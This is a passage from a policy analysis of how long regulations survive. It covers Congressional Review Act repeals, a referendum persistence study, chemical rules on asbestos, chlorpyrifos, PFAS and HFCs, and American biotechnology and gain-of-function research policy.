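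| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Trump | Obama |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | Trump |
| 2025, to 11 December | 22 | Trump | Biden |

The other years from 1996 to 2024 had none. Congress passed more resolutions than this, but presidents protect their own agencies' rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 that presidents vetoed, 11 of them by Biden in 2023 and 2024. In practice, the Act works only when a new president succeeds one from the other party and has a friendly Congress.

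Congress overturns few of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year. Even in 2025, the chance that it would overturn a given recent rule was probably below 1%. The risk was much higher for a controversial rule published just before an election, and an agency can reduce that risk by finishing the rule earlier.

That advice became less reliable in 2025, when Congress overturned a land-use plan for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska that dated from April 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had determined that the plan was a rule under the Act. Trump signed the resolution in December 2025, more than three and a half years after the plan's adoption. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) records that Congress used the same route against several other land plans.

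The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this practice breaks the law and threatens countless agency actions previously regarded as settled. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, February 2026) found no sign that the effort was slowing. If it continues, agency decisions that never went to Congress may never become safe from this kind of reversal.

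### What happens after a close referendum

Studies of repeal don't show whether passing a law that survived for a century made a lasting difference, or whether the country would have adopted it a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to distinguish these possibilities in a study of more than 800 state policies. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

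Freitas-Groff collected only American state referendums since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy with 50.4% of the vote and one with 49.6% probably had almost the same support, and bad weather or another contest on the ballot could have decided which of them passed. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would not isolate the effect of passing, because voters usually pass popular policies, which would have better prospects decades later whatever the result.

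Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A policy's chance of being in force later should change only gradually as its vote share rises, so any jump at the threshold measures the effect of passing. Freitas-Groff compared how many policies on each side of the threshold were in force 20, 40 and 100 years later.

A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, along with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap between the two groups had shrunk from 100 percentage points on the day of the vote to about 40.

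Most of that shrinkage came from states later adopting policies that had narrowly failed. Over a century, the share of those policies in effect rose by nearly 40 percentage points, while the share of narrowly passed policies in effect fell by a little over 20. A policy that had narrowly passed faced an average risk of disappearing of only about 0.2% a year. Narrow defeats often lasted too, and many of the defeated policies were never adopted.

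Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years, but states had not necessarily repealed half the policies by then. The effect faded more slowly over time. The gap after a century was 40 points, whereas a constant 50-year half-life would have left 25.

Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance and looked at official forecasts of its effect on state budgets. Persistence did not differ on either measure, which suggests that old policies don't survive just because nobody cares about them. Excluding arguably obsolete policies made the persistence effect larger, because states often repeal them. Persistence was also similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Smaller samples of federal legislation and of referendums abroad gave results in the same direction.

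#### Persistence and attention

Freitas-Groff found little evidence that policies last because they create their own defenders or because voters come to like them. Declining public interest fitted the data better as an explanation. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its normal level, and neither side can gather enough support to change the result.

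If that is right, policies that people keep caring about should be less persistent. Freitas-Groff did find that the effect of passing a policy was less persistent for policies that affected more people directly and for those that had received more news coverage well before the vote. The difference was modest, and the study did not find that prominent policies disappear within a few years.

Room for bargaining also seemed to matter. Failed proposals more often came back in a weaker form when they concerned taxes, which can be set at many levels, or when they were bills in Congress, where members can keep rewriting a text until it passes.

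#### Limits of the design

The method is strongest for close votes, but most policies aren't decided by close votes. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that for proposals with more than 55% support, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller, because popular proposals that fail have a better chance of passing later.

Repeated votes also complicate the estimate. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that when a place can vote again, the long-term effect of the first result gets mixed up with the short-term effects of later ones. This mixing is part of the answer to Freitas-Groff's main question, whether passing a policy today changes what is in force later. It is more of a problem for estimating what a single campaign achieves if its backers never try again. Freitas-Groff estimates that effect at around 60 points instead of 40, but this assumes that passing a policy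 on a fifth attempt has the same lasting effect as passing it on the first.

The 100-year figure also comes only from votes held in the early twentieth century, because later votes took place less than 100 years ago. This censoring doesn't bias the comparison between winners and losers from the same period, but applying the figure to policies from the 2020s requires assuming that they will age like those from the 1910s.

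#### A faster return in land votes

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same kind of design to American towns' votes on whether to pay for preserving open land. The data cover 1,640 referendums in 1,031 municipalities from 1988 to 2012. Over the next five years, towns where a proposal narrowly failed held 0.47 more referendums on average than towns where one narrowly passed, and approved 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the towns tried again and more than a quarter succeeded.

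(Their reading is a little loose. The figures are differences in the average number of referendums, and some towns held several.)

If it is roughly right, the losing side recovered much faster than in the state referendums, where it took up to a century to reach just under 40%. Land votes may be easier to repeat, because a town can put a similar purchase on the next ballot. But on average, the narrow losers never raised as much money for conservation as the narrow winners.

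The study measures how long a defeat lasts, but it provides little evidence about how long a victory lasts, because a town that wins the vote usually buys the land, and changing its mind later would not simply restore the old situation. Together with the state data, the study suggests that the losing side has its best chance of reversing a decision in the years just after it.

### Missing from the samples

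All of these samples depend on formal records. Congress publishes its statutes, the National Archives and the Federal Register track executive orders, and states certify referendum results. Guidance has no comparable record of when each document began and ended. The studies of executive orders also omit presidential memoranda. Presidents have used memoranda for decades to impose and lift the "Mexico City" policy, which denies American aid to foreign groups that provide abortions. That policy has changed at each handover between the parties since 1993. Counting memoranda might make presidential policy look less stable than it does from executive orders alone.

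Nobody keeps an official register of voluntary pledges either. A company can reword a promise on its website, and outsiders may not notice unless someone saved the old version. A researcher would have to build the list from scratch, much as Birkhead and Ragusa did for repeals. The figures for statutes are a poor substitute because pledges are much easier to drop.

The samples contain too few policies on fast-moving technologies for separate estimates, and Freitas-Groff cautions that his data can't show whether a particular field, such as pollution control, differs from the others. The datasets on statutes end in 2012, before modern gene editing or large language models. Rules on these technologies are also too new for anyone to know whether their risk of repeal falls after ten years, as it does for major laws.

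The findings on attention give some reason to expect rules on AI to be shorter-lived. A referendum on a state's court system can drop out of the news for fifty years, but each new AI model brings the rules on AI back into the news and gives their opponents another chance to seek repeal.

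## Chemical regulation: reversals by courts, agencies and elections

The studies of statutes and executive orders contain little about agency rules, apart from the few that Congress overturns. Chemical safety helps fill that gap because governments have regulated it for decades, largely through agency rules, and most steps have left a dated notice or court opinion. Famous cases aren't enough to estimate a hazard rate, but they show how long it takes to undo a rule by each route and what reasons judges and officials gave.

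### Asbestos

In July 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other diseases. The agency had worked on the ban for ten years and planned to phase it in by 1996. In October 1991, 27 months later, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

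The judges did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, but the Toxic Substances Control Act, the 1976 law EPA had used, required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly assessed the options in between. The judges also thought some of the costs were absurd. By EPA's figures, the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars. Over 13 years, the bans would prevent fewer than half as many deaths as Americans would suffer from swallowed toothpicks.

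An election doesn't explain this reversal, since George H. W. Bush was president throughout. The reversal lasted because EPA did not rewrite the ban and, for the next 25 years, barely used its power to restrict chemicals already on the market. American firms gave up most asbestos anyway, largely because they feared lawsuits. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, dates modern asbestos litigation to a 1973 ruling by the same court in an insulation worker's case. By the 2020s, only chlorine manufacturers still imported raw asbestos.

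Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test in June 2016. The House passed the reform 403 to 12, and the chemical industry supported it, partly because companies wanted one federal system in place of many state ones. In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Replacing the annulled ban took more than 32 years, even though hardly anyone still used the material.

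In June 2025 the Trump administration's EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would spend about thirty months reconsidering the new ban because parts of it might go further than necessary. Three weeks later, after protests from health groups, the agency dropped the plan.

Lawsuits against the ban continued, with the chemical industry arguing that it went too far and a steelworkers' union and a group of health organisations arguing that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had properly shown that it had standing, the legal right to sue. The industry groups had given one sentence and a citation on standing in their opening brief.

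Gelman notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to outlast a challenge in an appeals court. But there have been only two such bans, and the judges never considered whether the second was lawful.

A ruling from the same court suggests that it might have lost. On 15 September 2026, another panel annulled EPA's 28-month-old rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges also annulled the risk finding behind the rule, so EPA cannot write a milder rule on the same basis. Engelhardt calls the solvent rule "similar" to the asbestos ban and declines to discuss what the solvent rule's annulment means for future cases.

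Courts can therefore still overturn chemical rules despite the 2016 reform, and chance partly determines which court hears a case. Opponents challenged the asbestos ban in several circuits. When opponents file in more than one circuit within ten days of a rule's publication, a judicial panel randomly picks one of those circuits to hear the case.

### Chlorpyrifos

Farmers have used the insecticide chlorpyrifos on fruit, grain and vegetables since the 1960s. Several studies link exposure before birth to poorer brain development, and in 2007 environmental groups petitioned EPA to end its use on food. To do that, the agency has to revoke the pesticide's "tolerances", the amounts of residue it allows on each crop.

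| Date | Step | Time since previous step | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | EPA under Obama proposes to revoke all tolerances | – | It could not conclude that combined exposure from food and water was safe |
| March 2017 | EPA under Trump refuses the petition | 17 months | The science on brain development was unsettled, and farmers needed certainty |
| August 2021 | EPA under Biden revokes all tolerances | 4 years 5 months | The Ninth Circuit had ordered it to find the residues safe or end them, and it could not find them safe |
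| November 2023 | The Eighth Circuit annuls the ban | 26 months | EPA had not properly considered keeping eleven crop uses that its own staff thought could be safe |
| December 2024 | EPA proposes to keep the eleven uses and revoke the rest | 13 months | The Eighth Circuit's ruling |

The only reversal of a ban here is the one in 2023, because the refusal in 2017 ended only a proposal. Elections changed what the agency wanted to do, but one court forced it to issue the ban and another annulled it. The Eighth Circuit's objection resembles the one in the asbestos case. Both times, an agency chose a nearly complete ban, and judges found that it had not considered narrower options enough. A narrower ban might have protected more people over ten years, though fewer at first.

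The ruling put the tolerances back into force. The European Union refused to renew its approval of chlorpyrifos in January 2020, and California ended nearly all use by the end of that year. Both bans stayed in place while the federal ban was imposed and then overturned. Corteva, the largest manufacturer, stopped making chlorpyrifos in 2020, citing falling sales.

### The chemical accident rule

EPA's rule on preventing chemical accidents is a clearer case of policy changing with the presidency. It applies to plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the rule's recent history as "regulatory oscillation across administrations".

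| Published | President | Change | Time since previous version | EPA's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Clinton | Requires hazard assessments, prevention programmes and emergency plans | – | Congress had ordered it in 1990 |
| January 2017 | Obama | Adds outside audits, reviews of safer technology and public information | Over 20 years | Recent explosions and fires |
| December 2019 | Trump | Removes most of the new prevention requirements | 2 years 11 months | Better compliance at some plants would do more than new duties for all |
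| March 2024 | Biden | Restores and extends them | 4 years 3 months | A presidential order on public health and climate |
| February 2026 (proposal) | Trump | Would remove or cut back many of them | 1 year 11 months | Duplication, cost and a lack of data showing fewer accidents |

The 2017 version of the rule grew out of an explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, in April 2013. The blast killed twelve first responders and two members of the public, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018). President Obama ordered a review that August, and EPA issued the rule three and a half years later, a week before he left office. The explosion raised H, the expected harm in the earlier inequality, but by the time EPA finished, the accident had faded from public attention and a hostile administration was about to take over.

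The new administration delayed the rule three times in five months, by a week, then 90 days, then 20 months, saying it needed time to reconsider. In August 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck down the longest delay because the Clean Air Act allows only a three-month pause for reconsideration. The ruling did not stop EPA from removing most of the new prevention requirements sixteen months later, after going through the full rulemaking procedure.

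Most plants never had to meet the main requirements of the 2017 rule. It gave them until March 2021 to arrange outside audits and review safer technology, but EPA repealed both duties fifteen months before that date. The 2024 rule reimposed them and sets most of its new deadlines in May 2027. If EPA repeals the duties again before then, it will have withdrawn them both times before the deadline to comply.

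Rules also take longer to become entrenched when their compliance deadlines are late. A three-year deadline gives opponents most of a four-year presidential term to reverse a rule before plants must comply. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA asks plants whether they have spent anything on compliance yet.

Early repeal also limits the evidence on whether a rule works. In 2016 EPA put the yearly damage from accidents at plant sites at $274.7 million and the cost of its proposal at $131.2 million, but it could not estimate how much damage the rule would prevent. In its 2026 proposal, EPA projects savings of $235 to $240 million a year, mostly from dropping the duty to install safer technology at some plants. It justifies some of the cuts by citing a lack of specific data showing that the standards reduce accidents. That lack of data is a fair objection to an expensive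 rule, but EPA could hardly have collected such data on duties that it repealed before they applied.

The timing suggests that the election mattered more than any new evidence. On 30 December 2024, EPA refused a petition to reconsider its 2024 Risk Management Program rule. Ten weeks later, on 12 March 2025, it announced under a new president that it would reconsider the rule. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the revisions as a proposal, so the 2024 rule was still in place seventeen months after the announcement.

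Yet the 1996 programme has lasted thirty years. Every later version has kept the requirements that plants assess their hazards, run a prevention programme and file a plan with EPA. The parties agree on these core duties but reverse each other's additions to them.

### Drinking water, and courts as a brake

EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024. PFAS are industrial chemicals that barely break down in nature, and some cause serious illness. The rule allowed 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS and 10 parts per trillion each for three others, and it set a combined limit for certain mixtures (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). Water suppliers had until 2029 to comply.

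In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give suppliers until 2031 to meet them, and that it would rescind the rest. Many people took this as the end of those limits, but it changed nothing in law. The Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker at Harvard, records what followed:

- In September 2025 EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to annul the limits it no longer wanted, on the ground that it had skipped a required round of public comment when it made them.
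- In January 2026 the court refused, because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action".
- In February EPA asked the court to set aside the dispute over those limits while it wrote a new rule. The court refused in March.
- In May EPA formally proposed to rescind the limits and, separately, to extend the deadline for PFOA and PFOS.
- In September the court heard the case.

Jones reports that neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026, so every limit was still law eighteen months after EPA said it would drop some of them. Twenty-six Democratic senators have asked EPA to withdraw the rescission (Willson 2026, *Dems ask EPA to reconsider 'forever chemicals' rollback*). If the rescission goes through, it will be a reversal for the chemicals it covers. The extension for PFOA and PFOS is only a delay. EPA under Trump has said it will defend those two limits in court, which is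 fairly good evidence of a consensus on them.

EPA's stated reason for the rescission is procedural and does not concern the chemicals' safety. The agency may have chosen this reason because the Safe Drinking Water Act requires a revised standard to protect health at least as well as the old one. EPA can avoid that requirement if it shows that the limits were never valid.

The agency tried a similar shortcut with its 2024 soot standard. It asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the standard down, arguing that the agency's previous leaders had exceeded their authority and ignored costs. A unanimous panel refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). If these requests had succeeded, EPA would have avoided the usual repeal procedure. Courts have made it harder for a new administration to drop a rule quickly, but they have done less to stop one willing to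 spend two or three years on the full procedure.

Courts annulled the asbestos, chlorpyrifos and methylene chloride rules 27, 26 and 28 months after publication. These intervals reflect how long a lawsuit takes more than how the politics of chemicals changed. A disputed rule therefore faces a second period of risk about two years after publication, whoever is president.

### Europe's promised revision of REACH

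The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006. It requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import and to supply safety data, and it lets the EU restrict the dangerous ones. In October 2020 the European Commission promised to strengthen it as part of a strategy for a "toxic-free environment". One aim was to restrict the most harmful substances in consumer products in groups, rather than one at a time, since regulators had often spent years on a single chemical.

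The Commission planned to publish its proposal to revise REACH in 2022. In October 2022 it moved the date to the end of 2023, and in October 2023 it left the revision out of its work programme for 2024. In July 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, brought the revision back for her second term with a different purpose, to "simplify" REACH. The Commission then scheduled a targeted revision for late 2025, but in September 2025 its internal scrutiny board rejected the supporting impact assessment. By the end of 2025, five years after promising the revision, the Commission had not published a proposal.

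Competitiveness was the main argument for the change. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European gas prices soared and chemical companies began to close plants. In May 2023 President Macron of France called for a pause in new European environmental rules. In February 2024 industry leaders met von der Leyen in Antwerp and asked for cheaper energy and less regulation. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness strengthened their case that September.

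The European chemical industry's share of world sales had fallen from over a quarter in the early 2000s to about 13% in 2023. The revision had not taken effect, so it could not have closed any plants, and expensive gas and the growth of Chinese production explain much more of the fall. The industry had a better argument about future investment, since a company that expects stricter rules may build its next plant elsewhere. Evidently, a competitiveness shock can stop a safety policy even when the policy did not contribute to the shock.

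REACH remained in force, and the Commission used it to restrict microplastics in September 2023 and one group of PFAS a year later. It never repealed a requirement on companies, so a count of repeals would not include this case. But within four years the Commission changed the aim of its promise from making the law stricter to making it simpler. A change of party explains little of this, because the governing coalition had not changed much and von der Leyen was president of the Commission throughout.

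### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosols. Every UN member state has joined it, and the parties have tightened it several times. Its design differs from that of the other chemical policies, and the differences affect every term in the earlier inequality.

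Substitutes kept the cost of compliance (C) down. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and went on to sell replacements. A company that has built a factory to make a substitute gains when the old chemical disappears. The treaty therefore gave some companies a financial reason to defend it, which raised the political difficulty of repeal (R).

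The treaty's trade measures changed G, the ground lost to rivals, by barring parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out to gain an advantage would instead lose customers and suppliers, and would lose more as membership grew.

Poorer countries had less reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had mostly caused. The treaty gave them about ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed that richer countries would finance a fund to cover the additional cost of switching. China and India joined the treaty within the next two years. The fund has since spent several billion dollars.

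The treaty also has an adjustment procedure for acting on new evidence. Scientific and technical panels report at least every four years. The parties can then change the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds all parties without further ratification. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The original treaty would only have halved the use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their date forward to 1996.

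Even so, the policy has failed in places. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government tightened enforcement. The policy had been reversed locally in practice, and the reversal ended because outsiders could measure the gas in the air without anyone's permission.

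The Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to how long an ordinary chemical rule will last, because few companies made CFCs and the largest could profit from replacing them. Asbestos, by contrast, had no single substitute for all its uses, and farmers who lose a pesticide get nothing in return.

### Hydrofluorocarbons in 2026

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase down HFCs as well. In December 2020 Congress passed and Trump signed the AIM Act, which cuts American supply by 85% by 2036. The Senate approved the 2016 amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. In October 2023 EPA issued a rule setting deadlines for each kind of new equipment to stop using the most damaging HFCs.

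In May 2026 EPA relaxed that rule, giving some industries, including supermarket refrigeration, five more years (Chemnick, 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). EPA officials said the changes would help unburden businesses (Gray, *EPA Final Rule's Impact on R-410A Deadlines*).

Much of the industry objected. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash from American manufacturers. HARDI, which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, announced in June that it was suing along with two contractors' associations (HARDI, 2026). It called the departure from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Eighteen Democratic-led states, Washington, D.C. and New York City sued in July (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue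 EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026).

Industries rarely sue for stricter deadlines, but the theory of entrenchment predicts that companies that have already paid for new products will do so. The companies are also protecting their sales, and supermarkets that have not yet replaced their refrigerators may welcome the delay. The industry's lawsuit did not prevent the change either, though a court may still undo it.

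The president who signed the AIM Act in 2020 has delayed part of an EPA rule made under it, but the Act's limits on total supply and their timetable still stand. The limits tighten to a 70% cut in 2029 regardless of which refrigerators supermarkets are using by then, so prolonged demand for the gas could make it scarce and expensive. Kurt reports in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case against EPA's use of the Act, leaving in place a ruling for the agency.

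## Biotechnology: moratoriums, gene research and modified crops

Courts and new presidents undid most of the chemical rules, seldom because anyone had shown that a chemical was safer than regulators had thought. The standard example of a government loosening its rules for that reason comes from biotechnology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, restricted genetic engineering in 1976. It began to relax the restrictions two and a half years later, after many biologists had concluded that they had overestimated the danger. Historians still disagree about how much that conclusion influenced the NIH's decision.

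### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, belongs to a species that lives in the human gut, and the signatories feared that an altered strain might escape and spread, though they had no evidence that one would.

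This moratorium was voluntary and ended after seven months, much as planned. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. In June 1976, 16 months later, NIH made a detailed version of that scheme a condition of its grants. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

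NIH published the first major loosening of its guidelines in December 1978, 2 years 6 months after they appeared. It exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment level for many others. By April 1982, after 5 years 10 months, NIH had exempted most experiments and removed the last outright bans. The 1978 change was only an amendment, but the changes up to 1982 together come close to a reversal, since most researchers no longer had to meet the guidelines' main requirement.

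The guidelines lost most of their force in their first six years, but they are still in effect after fifty, and universities still run the biosafety committees they require. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the draft would extend to unmodified disease-causing organisms.

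#### Evidence or competition?

British experiments in 1975 found that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, survived poorly in the human gut. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the risk. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to NIH their unanimous view that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had urged caution in 1974 and then designed a weakened strain for the NIH guidelines, wrote to the agency in 1977 that he no longer thought K-12 experiments endangered the public. When NIH loosened the guidelines, it relaxed them most for K-12 experiments, as one would expect if the evidence drove the decision.

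Susan Wright, a historian of science, disputes this account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that the Falmouth agreement was narrower than NIH and the press made it seem. The participants agreed about epidemics, but some still worried about smaller hazards, such as a bacterium producing a hormone in a laboratory worker's gut. NIH's most direct test was to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and expose mice to it. The results, published in 1979, after the first loosening, were mostly reassuring, although a few arrangements of the viral DNA infected mice.

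Wright puts more weight on competition. Genentech, a company founded in 1976, announced in September 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria. It used synthetic genes, which were exempt from the strictest containment rules. A rival team from Harvard, working with natural human DNA, had to fly to a British military laboratory that month to work in a secure enough room. Scientists lobbying against stricter laws warned Congress that research would move abroad, and none of the bills to regulate the research passed.

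The pattern of loosening doesn't show whether evidence or competition drove it, because K-12 had the best safety data and was also the organism that most laboratories and companies wanted to use. In terms of the earlier inequality, the expected harm H fell just as the cost of compliance C and the ground lost to rivals G rose. Curtiss's change of mind suggests that the evidence did persuade people, and NIH would probably not have relaxed the rules if the early tests had gone badly. Competition probably affected how much evidence NIH considered enough. Whatever prompted the loosening, it looks right in hindsight, because nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the fifty years since.

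### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The risks of recombinant DNA were easier to test than those in later disputes, because researchers could feed the modified bacteria to mice. No experiment can show how often a well-run laboratory will let a pandemic virus escape. American policy on "gain-of-function" research, which alters pathogens so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease, has therefore changed more with accidents, a pandemic and elections than with measurements of the risk.

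| Date | Step | Time since previous step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | – | Accidents at federal laboratories |
| December 2017 | NIH ends the pause and proposals get a case-by-case review | 3 years 2 months | The end of the policy review that the pause was waiting for |
| May 2024 | Wider policy, due to take effect a year later | 6 years 5 months | The Covid-19 pandemic |
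| May 2025 | Presidential order to suspend "dangerous" work and replace the 2024 policy | 1 year | A new president, who called the old oversight too weak |
| July 2026 | New policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" work | 1 year 2 months | The 2025 order |

The 2014 pause followed biosafety incidents at federal research facilities, as Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on 'gain-of-function' studies* recounts. That summer, staff also found forgotten smallpox vials in a storeroom on NIH's campus. The U.S. Government (2014) expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, allowing six months for experts to deliberate and three to write the policy. Replacing it took more than three times as long. Temporary restrictions can also outlast their schedule if lifting them depends on finishing something difficult.

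The change of administration doesn't explain why the pause on funding gain-of-function research ended. The Obama administration published guidance for the new review system on 9 January 2017, eleven days before leaving office, and the Trump administration adopted a framework based on it that December, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). In 2016, drawing on a long commissioned risk assessment, experts advising the government had concluded that only a small subset of these experiments were risky enough to need extra oversight. That judgement is the closest this case comes to new safety evidence causing a reversal.

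#### The policy replaced on its last day of waiting

The pandemic revived the debate over risky pathogen research. The White House's May 2024 policy replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories and covered threats to crops and livestock as well as people, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) adds that the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Agencies and universities had a year to prepare.

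President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), institutions had already drawn up plans to comply. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy two days after the order. The universities had mostly spent their year on procedures, whereas the equipment distributors who sued over the refrigerant deadlines were selling products that depended on the rule.

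The order that revoked this policy after exactly a year calls for stricter oversight, though a list of revoked policies might count it as deregulation. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research "with insufficient levels of oversight" and tells agencies to suspend such work until a stricter policy is ready. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the order cautious support, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, though other experts called its wording vague and too broad.

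The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which the White House missed by more than ten months. Reason (2025) quoted an expert who saw no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, agencies suspended research without a settled definition of which research to suspend. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

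The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the work could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work or research done purely on computers, unless the computer work involves a foreign entity of concern. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to write the guidance, and another gives them 180.

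NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, calls it "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But Lipsitch told *Science* that in practice it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM, the microbiologists' society, objects that stopping whole categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

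The 2026 policy counts as a stricter replacement rather than a reversal because it keeps the earlier policy's main requirement. Federal money for the riskiest pathogen research still depends on special review, and some of that research can no longer get federal money at all. Administrations of both parties have restricted this work since 2014. They have agreed that some of these experiments are too dangerous to fund without special controls, and that agreement has lasted much longer than any of the documents that put it into effect. But for more than fourteen months universities didn't know which review rules they would have to follow, so the order also delayed the tighter system it called for.

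#### Screening DNA orders

The same order also disrupted a safety rule on buying synthetic DNA. Companies sell custom-made DNA, and a malicious customer could try to buy the pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2010, the federal government first asked sellers to screen orders voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a requirement that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. The resulting framework appeared in April 2024, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives 26 April 2025 as the start date for the requirements.

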